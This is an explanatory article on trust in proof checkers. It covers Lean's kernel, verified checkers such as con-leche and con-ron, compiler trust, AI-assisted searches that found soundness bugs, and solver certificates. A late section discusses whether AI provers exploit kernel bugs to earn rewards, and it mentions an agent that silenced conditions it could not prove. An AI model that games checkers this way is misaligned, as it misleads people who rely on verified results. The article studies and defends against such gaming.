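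| | Stored proof objects | Abstract type of theorems |
|---|---|---|
| A step is checked by | any checker that reads the stored proof | the kernel function that produces the theorem |
| Forged theorems are stopped by | rechecking the exported proof | the programming language's type checker |
| Trusted language system | the one that built the chosen checker | the one that runs the whole proof assistant |
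| Main cost | memory for the proofs | a second opinion requires rerunning or recording the proof |

Both designs therefore trust a compiler and a runtime. Storing the proof allows the user to choose different ones later.

Paulson objects that the kernels of systems like Lean contain too much. The developers of HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL derived inductive types and recursive functions from a few axioms. For an inductive definition, for example, they prove that a certain operation on sets has a least fixed point. The code that carries out these derivations is long, but a bug in it can only make a derivation fail, since every theorem still has to come from the kernel. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, so a bug in its code for them can produce a contradiction. Paulson also doubts that rechecking stored proofs has ever caught an error that a kernel let through.

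Lean's larger kernel makes some proofs shorter. The proof of `n + 1 = succ n` is a single `refl`, because the kernel does the arithmetic when it checks that the two sides are equal. An LCF-style system has to justify each step of that arithmetic with a call to the kernel.

### Lean4Lean

Researchers have verified proof checkers since at least 1997, when Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner formalised part of Coq in Coq. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, and Paulson recommends it to anyone whose main concern is soundness. MetaRocq, a verified checker for Rocq, is closer to what Lean needs, but according to Carneiro it cannot yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks some features the library uses.

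Carneiro instead built a complete kernel first, with the proofs to follow. This kernel, Lean4Lean, is a rewrite of Lean's C++ kernel in Lean. It performs the same steps in the same order, so most of the bugs and oddities that Carneiro found in one were also in the other. A proof that Lean4Lean is correct would therefore be evidence that the official kernel is too. In Carneiro's single-threaded tests, Lean4Lean took 58.8 minutes to check Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, while the C++ kernel took 44.5 minutes.

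The verification starts from a formal list of the rules of Lean's logic. Each main function of the kernel then gets a specification in terms of those rules:

- If the equality test returns "true" for two well-typed expressions, the rules make them equal.
- If reduction returns an expression, the rules make it equal to the original.
- If type inference returns a type for an expression, the rules give the expression that type.

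None of these specifications requires a function to return an answer, so a function that runs out of steps does not violate them. Carneiro proved them for the kernel's four central functions, with the environment held fixed. The paper lists inductive types and the code that adds new definitions to the environment as unfinished. The second is a serious gap because a kernel must be able to add definitions to be useful in practice.

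Another proof that seemed complete, in Carneiro's 2019 thesis, turned out to have a gap. It was meant to show that an expression has only one type, up to definitional equality. The proof assigns each derivation a level, and its induction works only if a substitution that combines levels *i* and *j* produces at most the larger of the two. The substitution can produce *i + j*, so the induction fails. Carneiro still expects the claim to be true. The proof that the kernel's code follows the rules depends on this claim, but the consistency of Lean's logic does not.

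The work also exposed a soundness bug that ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to find. The kernel stores a number with each expression to record whether it contains certain variables, so that it can skip work on expressions that have none. Carneiro could not prove that this number was always right, and discovered that it could overflow. When it did, the code reported an error but continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". An expression nested 2²⁴ (about 17 million) levels deep could therefore make the kernel treat two different universes as equal. Universes are the levels into which Lean sorts its types so that no type contains itself. The developers changed the code so that an overflow crashes the program. Carneiro's proof still relied on an assumption about this number that is false for expressions too large to occur. The verification can't be considered finished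 until that assumption is removed, because a false assumption makes it possible to prove anything in Lean.

Progress since then has been fast but is hard to confirm. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reported on 1 August that the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types. He also noted in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean4Lean had the same bug in nested types as the official kernel because it had copied that part of the code. He thought that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the verification to be complete within a few months. Breitner (2026) reported in *Riemann con leche* that by 3 December there were rumours that AI had completed the theory behind the verification, but nobody had published the result.

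### From a checker that justifies each step to con-leche

Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. In the summer of 2026, Breitner tried to build a "verifying" checker, which proves each of its own steps correct as it runs. Breitner did not want to wait for Lean4Lean, and the theory needed to verify a checker seemed to be missing. The new approach would not prove the checker correct in general, but every proof it accepted would come with a justification in a simpler logic.

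On 30 July Breitner asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to build this on top of nanoda, an existing Lean checker written in Rust. The new checker contained a small LCF-style proof system for set theory and translated every Lean expression *e* into a set [*e*]. It had to prove [*e*] = [*e′*] whenever it reduced *e* to *e′*, and [*e*] ∈ [*t*] whenever it inferred that *e* has type *t*. For the theorem above, reducing `n + 1` to `succ (n + 0)` would have required a proof that both denote the same set.

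After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Part of the slowdown came from building and passing around statements about sets, which could be very large. The rest came from a difference between types and sets. Suppose the checker has to reduce `(fun x => b) a` by putting `a` in place of `x`. If the typing rules are known to be well behaved, the whole expression having a type implies that `a` has the type the function expects. But knowing that [`(fun x => b) a`] belongs to some set does not show that [`a`] lies in the function's domain. The checker therefore had to infer types for the pieces and compare them before such a reduction, just to write the proof. Breitner called this extra work the "certification tax" and eventually abandoned the checker.

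One part of it that survived was code Breitner had written to justify nested types. The code constructs them from simpler types and proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the reduction rules hold. Breitner extended it into a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which can construct every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones. This is relevant to Paulson's objection because it shows that Lean's inductive types can also be derived rather than assumed. However, the derived rules are theorems, which the kernel does not apply automatically during reduction as it does its built-in rules.

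Con-leche is a later, verified checker written in Lean, and a single proof covers all its runs. The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

A model assigns a set to every type and an element of that set to every value of the type. In the model that Carneiro's thesis constructs, the set for `Nat` is countable and has the usual arithmetic. The model assigns a set with exactly one element to each true proposition and the empty set to each false one. If an accepted environment contained a proof of `False`, the model would have to assign that proof an element of the empty set, which has none. Therefore, con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`.

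The same would be true of a program that rejected everything. The evidence that con-leche accepts enough to be useful comes from running it. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Unlike the abandoned checker, it does not construct proofs while it runs, so the extra assurance adds no running time.

The largest test of external checkers so far came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that con-leche and nanoda both accepted the full exported proof within hours. Lean4Lean had accepted all 175,187 compiled modules. De Moura mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines and writes that the current way of running external checkers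 does not scale that far.

Breitner also has to update con-leche and its proof each time Lean's developers change the kernel's logic, which they are simplifying to make checkers easier to write.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof of con-leche assumes that the set theory in which it builds the model is consistent. Any such proof in Lean needs an assumption of this kind. Suppose Lean could prove, with no assumptions, that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`. If con-leche can check everything that Lean's logic can prove, this would be a proof in Lean that Lean is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so Lean would be inconsistent.

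This set theory is ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, plus the existence of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual operations on smaller sets, such as taking all subsets, never reach it. The model requires these cardinals to represent Lean's universes. A universe that contains two types must also contain the type of functions between them, and the collection of sets below an inaccessible cardinal is closed in the same way. A single Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so it requires only finitely many of these cardinals.

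This assumption adds little to what a Lean user already accepts. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) cite earlier results by Werner and Carneiro that together show Lean's logic is consistent exactly when this set theory is.

Consistency alone would not make Lean's theorems true. If ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent after adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but the enlarged theory proves a falsehood. Bresolin and Mamino rule out this kind of failure for a large class of statements, those about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, by proving that Lean's logic can prove such a statement exactly when the set theory can. The class includes the twin prime conjecture. It also covers most claims about programs like `isort`, because logicians can encode lists of numbers as single numbers. Bresolin and Mamino checked in Lean that Lean proves whatever the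 set theory proves. The converse matters more for trusting Lean, and they support it with a written argument that uses Carneiro's model.

A more practical worry is that the official Lean kernel, which checked con-leche's proof, may have a soundness bug. If the proof depends on that bug, con-leche could be unsound despite its proof. The risk is smaller than when relying on the official kernel for every proof, since the bug would have to affect this one proof, which anyone can recheck with other kernels. Rechecking it with con-leche itself would add little, because an unsound checker might well accept a false proof of its own soundness.

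People also have to read the theorem, because it could be valid but of little use if the formal definition of "model" were too loose. They have to check that definition and the assumption about set theory, and confirm that the theorem is about the same checking function that users run. Claude wrote the proof, so con-leche is itself verified software written by a language model, and it has the same weak point as `isort`.

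Con-leche guarantees that the accepted environment is free of contradictions, whatever theorems it contains, so somebody still has to confirm that the intended theorem is there. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers isolated Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two tools to compare it with the theorem Alpöge had proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists this comparison separately from the proof check. The announcement also describes con-leche and its Rust counterpart, con-ron, as formally proved, "relative to set theory", never to accept a false proof. That is accurate for the algorithm, but the programs volunteers ran also depended on compilers.

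### Compilers and the regress of trust

The theorem about con-leche concerns its source code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running program accept a false proof. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The result, con-ron, has a proof that it refines con-leche's algorithm, meaning it gives only answers the algorithm allows.

That proof depends on Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into mathematical functions. Aeneas uses Rust's type system to avoid reasoning about memory, which works for programs without `unsafe` code and without data that can change through shared references (Ho and Protzenko, *Aeneas*, 2022). Aeneas is therefore part of con-ron's trusted computing base. If it translated some Rust code wrongly, the theorem would be about a different program from the one the Rust compiler builds.

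De Moura argues that users should run both. Since con-leche's algorithm has a proof, any remaining unsoundness most likely comes from Lean's compiler or runtime, including its library for large integers. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler and runtime. This is a good argument, although the two toolchains are not fully independent. Both can end up relying on LLVM, Rust's compiler directly and Lean's through clang. The two checkers also share an algorithm, so comparing them cannot reveal a mistake in it:

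| Fault | Could con-ron expose it in con-leche? | Could nanoda? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler or runtime | yes | yes |
| LLVM | only if con-ron escapes the same error | only if nanoda escapes the same error |
| The algorithm, after a kernel bug let a false proof through | no | yes |
| The set theory is inconsistent | no | no |
| The theorem's statement is not what the user meant | no | no |

Verifying the compilers as well would remove some of these entries, but each new proof needs a checker, and that checker needs a compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, illustrated the problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a C compiler that, when it compiled the Unix login program, inserted code that accepted a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so Thompson also made the compiler insert both additions into the new compiler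 when it compiled itself. He could then delete them from the source. Compiling the clean source with the tampered compiler produced another tampered compiler, and the tampering would not be visible in the source of either the compiler or the login program.

Much of Lean is written in Lean, including a growing share of its compiler, so each version needs an earlier version to build it. A tampered version could recognise con-leche and make it accept one particular false proof, even though the theorem about con-leche's source code would still be true.

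David A. Wheeler developed a test for such tampering, called diverse double-compiling, in work published from 2005 onwards. The test requires a compiler's source code, an executable that supposedly came from compiling that source with itself, and a second, unrelated compiler for the same language.

1. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler. The result differs from the suspect executable byte by byte, since another compiler generated its machine code, but it should behave in the same way.
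2. Use that result to compile the source again. Because two compilers that behave the same give the same output, the new executable should match the suspect one exactly.

If the two executables match, the suspect one corresponds to its source, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trap. If they differ, the cause may be tampering or something harmless, such as a time stamp in the file. The method works only if compiling the same source always gives the same output.

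The unrelated compiler can have bugs as long as it compiles this one source correctly. To defeat the test, an attacker would have had to prepare both compilers in advance, and each further compiler makes that harder. The test cannot end the regress, because the unrelated compiler was also built with earlier tools, and both compilers run on hardware that nobody has checked in this way. It also cannot find a bug in the source code, because both compilers would reproduce it.

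Running con-leche and con-ron side by side applies the same idea to the checker's verdicts instead of a compiler's bytes. It can catch accidental compiler bugs that diverse double-compiling would miss, but only if they change the verdict on a proof that somebody checks. More directly, Appel's team suggested having a person compare the 3,900 machine instructions of their small checker with its source. That would remove the compiler from the trusted base, though the processor and the person's attention would still have to be trusted.

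## Searches for soundness bugs in proof checkers

Lean's official kernel, which checks most Lean proofs, does not yet have a soundness proof. Most of what we know about its reliability comes from searches in which people or language models try to make it accept something false. Anyone can confirm a success by running the checker on the resulting proof of `False`, whereas somebody has to work out whether a model's report of a bug in ordinary code is right.

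In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search several proof checkers. The search yielded seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and two in nanoda, the Lean checker written in Rust, but none in Lean's official kernel. By the end of August, other people had found seven soundness bugs in that kernel and one in the runtime it uses.

### Lean's bugs in July and August 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. A kernel must reject any value that mentions an undeclared variable. Lean's kernel did this for definitions and theorems, but not for opaque declarations, whose values are hidden from later proofs. Exploiting the bug required a metaprogram, Lean code that runs while Lean builds a file and can pass declarations directly to the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's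 *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the danger was limited because a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could already subvert its checks more directly. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that rechecks an exported copy of a proof outside the sandbox.

The next bug got far more attention. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

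The fault was in the code that rewrites a nested type as a group of ordinary types. If a type had a parameter that none of its constructors used, the rewriting dropped the parameter, and the kernel never type checked the argument supplied for it. nanoda did check the argument, but had an unrelated fault in its handling of projections, which are expressions that extract one field from a structured value. Kumar's file exploited both faults by supplying an argument that the official kernel did not check and that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

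Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda fault, and nanoda's developer fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but, as de Moura reports, cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at the same time because models had just become strong enough to find them.

Lean's front end would have rejected the faulty declaration if Kumar had written it as ordinary source code, so some people proposed restricting metaprograms. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker can also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations itself. The security company VulnCheck registered the bug as a medium-severity vulnerability (6.8 out of 10) in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*.

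Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found six more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness bug and two as having no known effect on soundness. One of the three soundness bugs was in the module system. Another let a user's names clash with the names of helper types the kernel creates for nested types. In the third, the kernel did not detect that some universe levels can be the level of propositions. Only this last bug could have misled someone who rechecked an exported copy with the official kernel alone. nanoda caught all six mistakes.

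In August Selsam used OpenAI's internal models to find three further ways to prove `False`. Lean's developers fixed them on 21 August.

One bug came from a shortcut in the kernel's equality test. The kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so if it had matched *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it also treated *a* and *c* as equal. That inference is correct, but the test is incomplete and could fail to find *a* and *c* equal when comparing them directly. The result therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. Selsam's input made the kernel generate a recursor whose type and computation rule did not match, which was enough to derive a contradiction. An OpenAI agent then wrote two separate exploits. Both were rejected by nanoda and by lean-inductive-models, Breitner's tool for constructing inductive types from simpler ones.

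The second bug concerned propositions. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise two "equal" proofs could contain the numbers 0 and 1, and it would follow that 0 = 1. To enforce this, the kernel must determine whether a type is a proposition. When that computation got stuck, the kernel treated the type as not being a proposition instead of rejecting the input, and so skipped the check that prevents data extraction. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), nanoda accepted the false proof too, while Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have the bug. They also had to repair a second copy of the faulty code elsewhere in the official kernel.

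The third bug was in Lean's runtime, where a counter could overflow and corrupt memory on a machine with at least 18 GB of free RAM. Checkers that do not use that runtime were unaffected.

All three bugs require a deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), so they matter mainly when checking proofs from untrusted sources. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a separate fault in Lean's compiled code, which affects only theorems that rely on native evaluation.

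| Fault | Class | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown variables in opaque declarations | missing check | comparator |
| Unused parameter of a nested type | missing check | nanoda, if up to date |
| Module system | not specified in the release notes | comparator; nanoda |
| Names of helper types | name clash | comparator; nanoda |
| Universe levels of propositions | incomplete simplification | nanoda |
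| Order-dependent equality test | faulty shortcut | nanoda; lean-inductive-models |
| Stuck test for propositions | wrong default answer | probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| Overflowing counter | memory corruption | any checker that does not use Lean's runtime |

These faults are all mistakes in the programs that implement Lean's logic, not contradictions in the logic itself, so checking a proof with a second program can help.

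### How independent the checkers are

Suppose each of two kernels has a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof. The chance that both accept it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, only if their failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in the other more or less likely.

The table above suggests how far from true this might be. For seven of the eight faults we know whether nanoda would have accepted the false proof because of the same mistake, and it would have done so once, on the stuck test for propositions. Suppose then that one seventh of each kernel's 1% risk comes from mistakes that all kernels share, and the rest is independent. The chance that *n* kernels all accept the false proof is approximately

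0.01/7 + (0.01 × 6/7)ⁿ

| Kernels that must all accept | All risk independent | One seventh shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 670 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 700 |

The second kernel still reduces the risk more than sixfold, but the third adds almost nothing, because extra kernels cannot remove the risk that all of them share. One in seven is a poor estimate of the shared fraction, since it rests on a single shared bug among faults that people were looking for in the official kernel. Whatever the exact fraction, adding kernels cannot reduce the total risk below the shared risk.

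Separately written programs can share mistakes even if nobody copies code. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical missile defence system. The students worked from the same specification without cooperating. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

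Lean's checkers show a similar pattern. The Lean Kernel Arena runs its 36 entries on 97 invalid proofs, and in late November nine entries accepted at least one of them. Six of the nine accepted the same proof, which tests the computation rules for nested types. Judging by their names, these six belong to four projects. If one checker from each project had made its two to four errors on randomly chosen proofs, the chance of all four accepting the same one would be about 1 in 19,000. This comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the tests target places where checkers tend to go wrong, and several of the nine are experiments that nobody uses for serious work.

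Copied code is a more obvious source of shared faults. Lean4Lean inherited the Collatz bug this way, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". The Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as a fork of nanoda that skips some comparisons between proofs. But ancestry is only a rough guide to which checkers share faults. On the stuck test for propositions, Lean4Lean was probably right and the separately written nanoda was wrong.

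This calculation applies to one given false proof, such as a model might produce by accident. It does not fit the Collatz file, because the file's two bugs were unrelated. Someone who builds a false proof on purpose can look for a bug in each kernel and try to combine them. If the chance of finding a usable bug in a given kernel were 30%, the chance of finding one in each of two kernels would be 9%, even with independent bugs. That is 900 times the 1 in 10,000 above.

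Combining bugs in different kernels is usually harder than finding them. Every kernel has to accept the whole file, so an attacker can't just put two exploits one after the other, because each kernel would reject the exploit meant for the other. The Collatz bug was unusually useful to an attacker because the official kernel ignored an entire expression, which could therefore contain any exploit that worked on nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) makes the same point and advises anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. An old version of a second checker is a much weaker safeguard because its bugs are public.

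### The dispute over proof objects

Two days before de Moura's postmortem, Paulson used the Collatz affair to argue that storing proofs for independent checkers is not worthwhile. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and in the Collatz case nanoda had failed too. Paulson compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere. Towing it causes the first car to break down, and the spare then turns out not to work.

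Paulson traces the bugs to features such as nested types, and observes that the systems that store proofs seem to be the ones that put everything into the kernel. Several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from pattern matching in recursive functions, which its kernel also handles. Isabelle and HOL Light keep such features outside the kernel.

De Moura's postmortem contains the best reply to Paulson on the first point, though it does not mention him. The independent checker nanoda caught all six of Selsam's July mistakes, and in August it rejected both exploits of the equality test. In each case, the official kernel accepted a false proof. Paulson could answer that somebody built each of these proofs to expose a bug. Nobody has yet reported a theorem that people believed until a second checker rejected it, but that is weak evidence against independent checkers. Such a theorem can turn up only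 if the official kernel has wrongly accepted one in normal use, and no such case is known either.

The bugs partly support Paulson on the second point. Two of the seven kernel bugs were in the code for nested types, and the exploits of the equality test worked through a recursor. Most of the others involved universes, projections or modules. A kernel for a simpler logic does not need these features, so its programmers have less to get wrong. But storing proofs does not seem to be the reason for the larger logic, since lean-inductive-models derives these types and still produces proofs that any checker can read. Paulson says he does not know exactly why systems like Lean build these features in, but he suspects a technical reason. Speed is probably part of the explanation.

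Bug counts cannot show which design is safer. Paulson writes that Isabelle has had more soundness bugs than HOL Light or HOL4 but far fewer than some other systems. OpenAI's strongest models attacked Lean over a summer, so Lean's count will look worse than that of any system that nobody has searched as hard. For a fair comparison, the same models would need the same amount of computing time on each kernel.

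Paulson and de Moura also favor different remedies. Paulson would choose a smaller kernel and, for the greatest assurance, a verified one. De Moura wants many kernels as well as verified ones, and the Lean FRO supports people who write new ones. A project could combine the two approaches. More kernels reduce the risk from programming mistakes made in only one of them, and a smaller logic leaves fewer places where every programmer might make the same mistake.

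### Whether models exploit checker bugs on their own

Models can find these bugs and turn them into working exploits when asked. People close to Lean have given different answers about whether models also do this unasked, while trying to prove a theorem. In March 2026 de Moura wrote that AI systems sometimes try to exploit bugs in checkers. In December Breitner called the concern theoretical and reported having seen no agent try this unasked, only publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky.

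The statements may be compatible, because de Moura's covers attempts of any kind, including those that somebody requested, while Breitner's covers only what he has seen. Neither de Moura nor Breitner would see most of the relevant behaviour, because models do most of their theorem proving inside AI companies, during training and evaluation.

The Collatz file is poor evidence that models cheat on their own. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, which sets out a bet between two people who work with formal methods, says that Kumar found the bug and used it to help launch a company. On the same page, Max, one of the two, thinks it unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs by looking for them or whether some emerged when a model in training exploited the kernel to earn a reward. Lean's release notes credit "AI adversarial testing" for the three August bugs, which suggests a deliberate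 search. They do not describe how OpenAI came across the July bugs.

Max expects models to cheat because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and Lean is an attractive setting for such training. An agent in Philipp's SPARK project did something similar when it silenced conditions it could not prove. But that agent used a documented language feature, which anyone can find by searching for one keyword. Finding an unknown kernel bug and building a proof around it takes much more work, and for many theorems a valid proof may be easier.

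The most direct evidence would be company records of what each agent was asked to do, what it tried and whether it was told to look for bugs. These records would have to include failed attempts, because an agent that tries to exploit the kernel and fails leaves no trace in the finished proof. A single well-documented case would refute the view that the danger is only theoretical. To support Breitner's view, the companies would have to search many transcripts and find no such attempts, using a method that reliably detects planted ones.

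Outsiders could also run several current kernels on the proofs that AI companies publish. If the official kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, somebody can investigate why. OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, for example, included Lean code for roughly 325 of them. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-generated Lean code needs. Agreement between kernels across all this code would suggest that successful exploits are rare, but it would not reveal failed attempts or bugs that all the kernels share.

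Max wins the bet, and $256 for charity, if within a year somebody posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and experienced Lean users discussing it take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be a misleading specification instead of a bug, so the result will not settle whether models exploit kernels. Thomas, who writes metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects models to cheat but has bet that reviewers would notice sooner. They can inspect a suspicious Lean proof in many ways, and an exploit that passes one inspection tends to fail another. For example, writing out the faulty type from the Collatz file as ordinary source code produces an error before the type reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about very long proofs, because reviewers can read a short file to find a small exploit but can't read 100 million lines.

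### Kernel Arena and lake check

After the Collatz affair, Lean's developers added the exploit to the Kernel Arena, which now tests every checker against it. In February 2026, Breitner's update to other Lean users listed only five checkers in the Arena. The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. A checker may decline a test without it counting as an error. Of the 27 entries that accepted no invalid proofs, several declined more than ten of the invalid proofs.

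A good score shows that a checker lacks the faults people have thought to test for. nanoda and the official kernel both had perfect scores on the invalid proofs in November. In August both had the bug in the test for propositions. People usually add a test after someone has found the bug it covers, so the Arena is most useful for keeping known bugs out of new checkers.

Lean's developers also made rechecking easier. Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check` exports a project's proofs and runs the official kernel on them in a sandbox, without the rest of Lean. This protects against metaprograms that interfere with the kernel's process. It would not have caught the Collatz file, because the same kernel makes the same mistake on the exported copy. The command `lake check --paranoid` also checks the proofs with nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel with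 a hardened memory allocator, which stops the program when it detects memory corruption.

In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and all five kernels together take just under two hours. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, and de Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million. If checking time grew in proportion to length, the five kernels would need about 39 hours of processor time for that project. They would have to repeat the full check after every change, because external checkers cannot yet recheck only what has changed.

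The developers have also made the kernel type check each recursor that it generates for an inductive type and confirm that the recursor's computation rules preserve types. Correct declarations still pass. If a bug elsewhere produces a recursor whose rules don't match its type, as in the exploit of the equality test, this check should reject the recursor.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a bug exists, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a kernel has a soundness bug, and a search would find it 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

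0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

If the search would find the bug only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. We therefore learn little from an unsuccessful search unless we know how good the searcher is.

In the March search, Claude Opus 4.6 found no proof of `False` in Lean's official kernel, although it had found bugs in Rocq and nanoda. The Collatz bug was already in the kernel then, since VulnCheck lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. By the end of August, people using other models had found seven bugs in Lean's kernel. The March result could therefore have misled readers into thinking that the kernel was more reliable than nanoda.

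A search that finds no bugs also covers only the version searched. Lean's developers are rewriting parts of the kernel's logic, and each change can introduce a bug or remove one that nobody had found.

The July and August bugs can be used to measure how well a search works. Version 4.32.0 contains the bugs that later releases fixed, so a team could run its search on that version and count how many it finds. The model would have to be trained before July, because a later one might reproduce the published reports. If the search found only two of the eight, its failure to find bugs in the current kernel would be weak evidence that the kernel is sound. Even a high score would apply only to bugs like these, which earlier searches had been able to find.

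## Certificates for solver answers

Anyone who doubts Lean's kernel can run another checker on the same proof. Users of Verus, Dafny and SPARK normally have no proof to recheck, only an SMT solver's answer that no counterexample exists. They have to trust both the solver and the tool that translates their code into formulas. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counted 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, leaving out blank lines, comments and tests.

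A solver can also output a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small program can check. Certificates can remove the solver from the TCB. The translation of the problem into the solver's input needs a separate check.

### From a Rust function to "unsat"

Shah and colleagues follow a small Verus function through this process. In a slightly changed form, it begins:

```
fn bound(v: &Vec<i32>) -> (m: i32)
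    ensures forall|k: int| 0 <= k < v.len() ==> v[k] <= m
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires the result `m` to be at least as large as every element of the list `v`. The body sets `m` to 0, goes through the list, and replaces `m` with `v[i]` whenever `v[i]` is larger. The programmer also supplies a loop invariant: before the pass for position `i`, `m` is at least as large as every element in front of `i`. Verus then has to show that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the specification at the end. Each of these tasks becomes a separate query, which Verus produces in stages:

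1. The Rust compiler parses and type checks the source code, and Verus takes over the compiler's internal representation of it.
2. Verus translates this representation into its own intermediate language, VIR.
3. It translates VIR into AIR, a simpler language of statements and assertions. One pass of the loop becomes, roughly, "assume the invariant for `i`, compute the new `m`, assert the invariant for `i + 1`".
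4. It turns the AIR code into a verification condition and prints the condition in SMT-LIB, the standard input format for SMT solvers.
5. z3 searches for values that make the printed formulas true.

In ordinary notation, with *m′* for the value of *m* after the pass, the query for preserving the invariant is:

```
0 ≤ i < len(v)
for all j:  if 0 ≤ j < i  then  v[j] ≤ m
m′ = (if v[i] > m then v[i] else m)
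not (for all j:  if 0 ≤ j < i + 1  then  v[j] ≤ m′)
```

The last line negates the statement Verus has to prove, so the proof succeeds if no values satisfy all four lines. Suppose some values did. The last line then gives a position *k* below *i* + 1 with *v*[*k*] > *m′*. If *k* < *i*, the second line gives *v*[*k*] ≤ *m*, and *m* ≤ *m′*, so *v*[*k*] ≤ *m′*. If *k* = *i*, the third line gives *v*[*k*] ≤ *m′*. Both cases contradict *v*[*k*] > *m′*. The real query is about 6,000 lines long, because Verus adds a large set of axioms about lists and other standard types.

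If z3 finds values that satisfy a query, anyone can check them by substitution. An "unsat" answer comes with nothing to inspect, so a wrong one looks the same as a right one. A mistake in the translation is just as hard to see. If Verus lost the "+ 1" in the last line, the query would still be unsatisfiable, but so would the query for a loop that never looked at `v[i]` and left `m` unchanged. z3 would be correct to report "unsat" for that second query, and Verus would accept a broken function.

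Dafny works in the same way, with an intermediate language called Boogie, and SPARK uses Why3. According to Shah and colleagues, program verifiers do not check solver proofs, although several solvers can produce them. One reason is the extra work of producing proofs. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, Z3 solved 98.0% of their Dafny queries without writing proofs and 66.5% when writing them. On a set of Verus queries, the rate fell only from 99.8% to 97.7%. The other reason is that Z3's own proof format does not cover everything Z3 can do.

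### A refutation that needs no search

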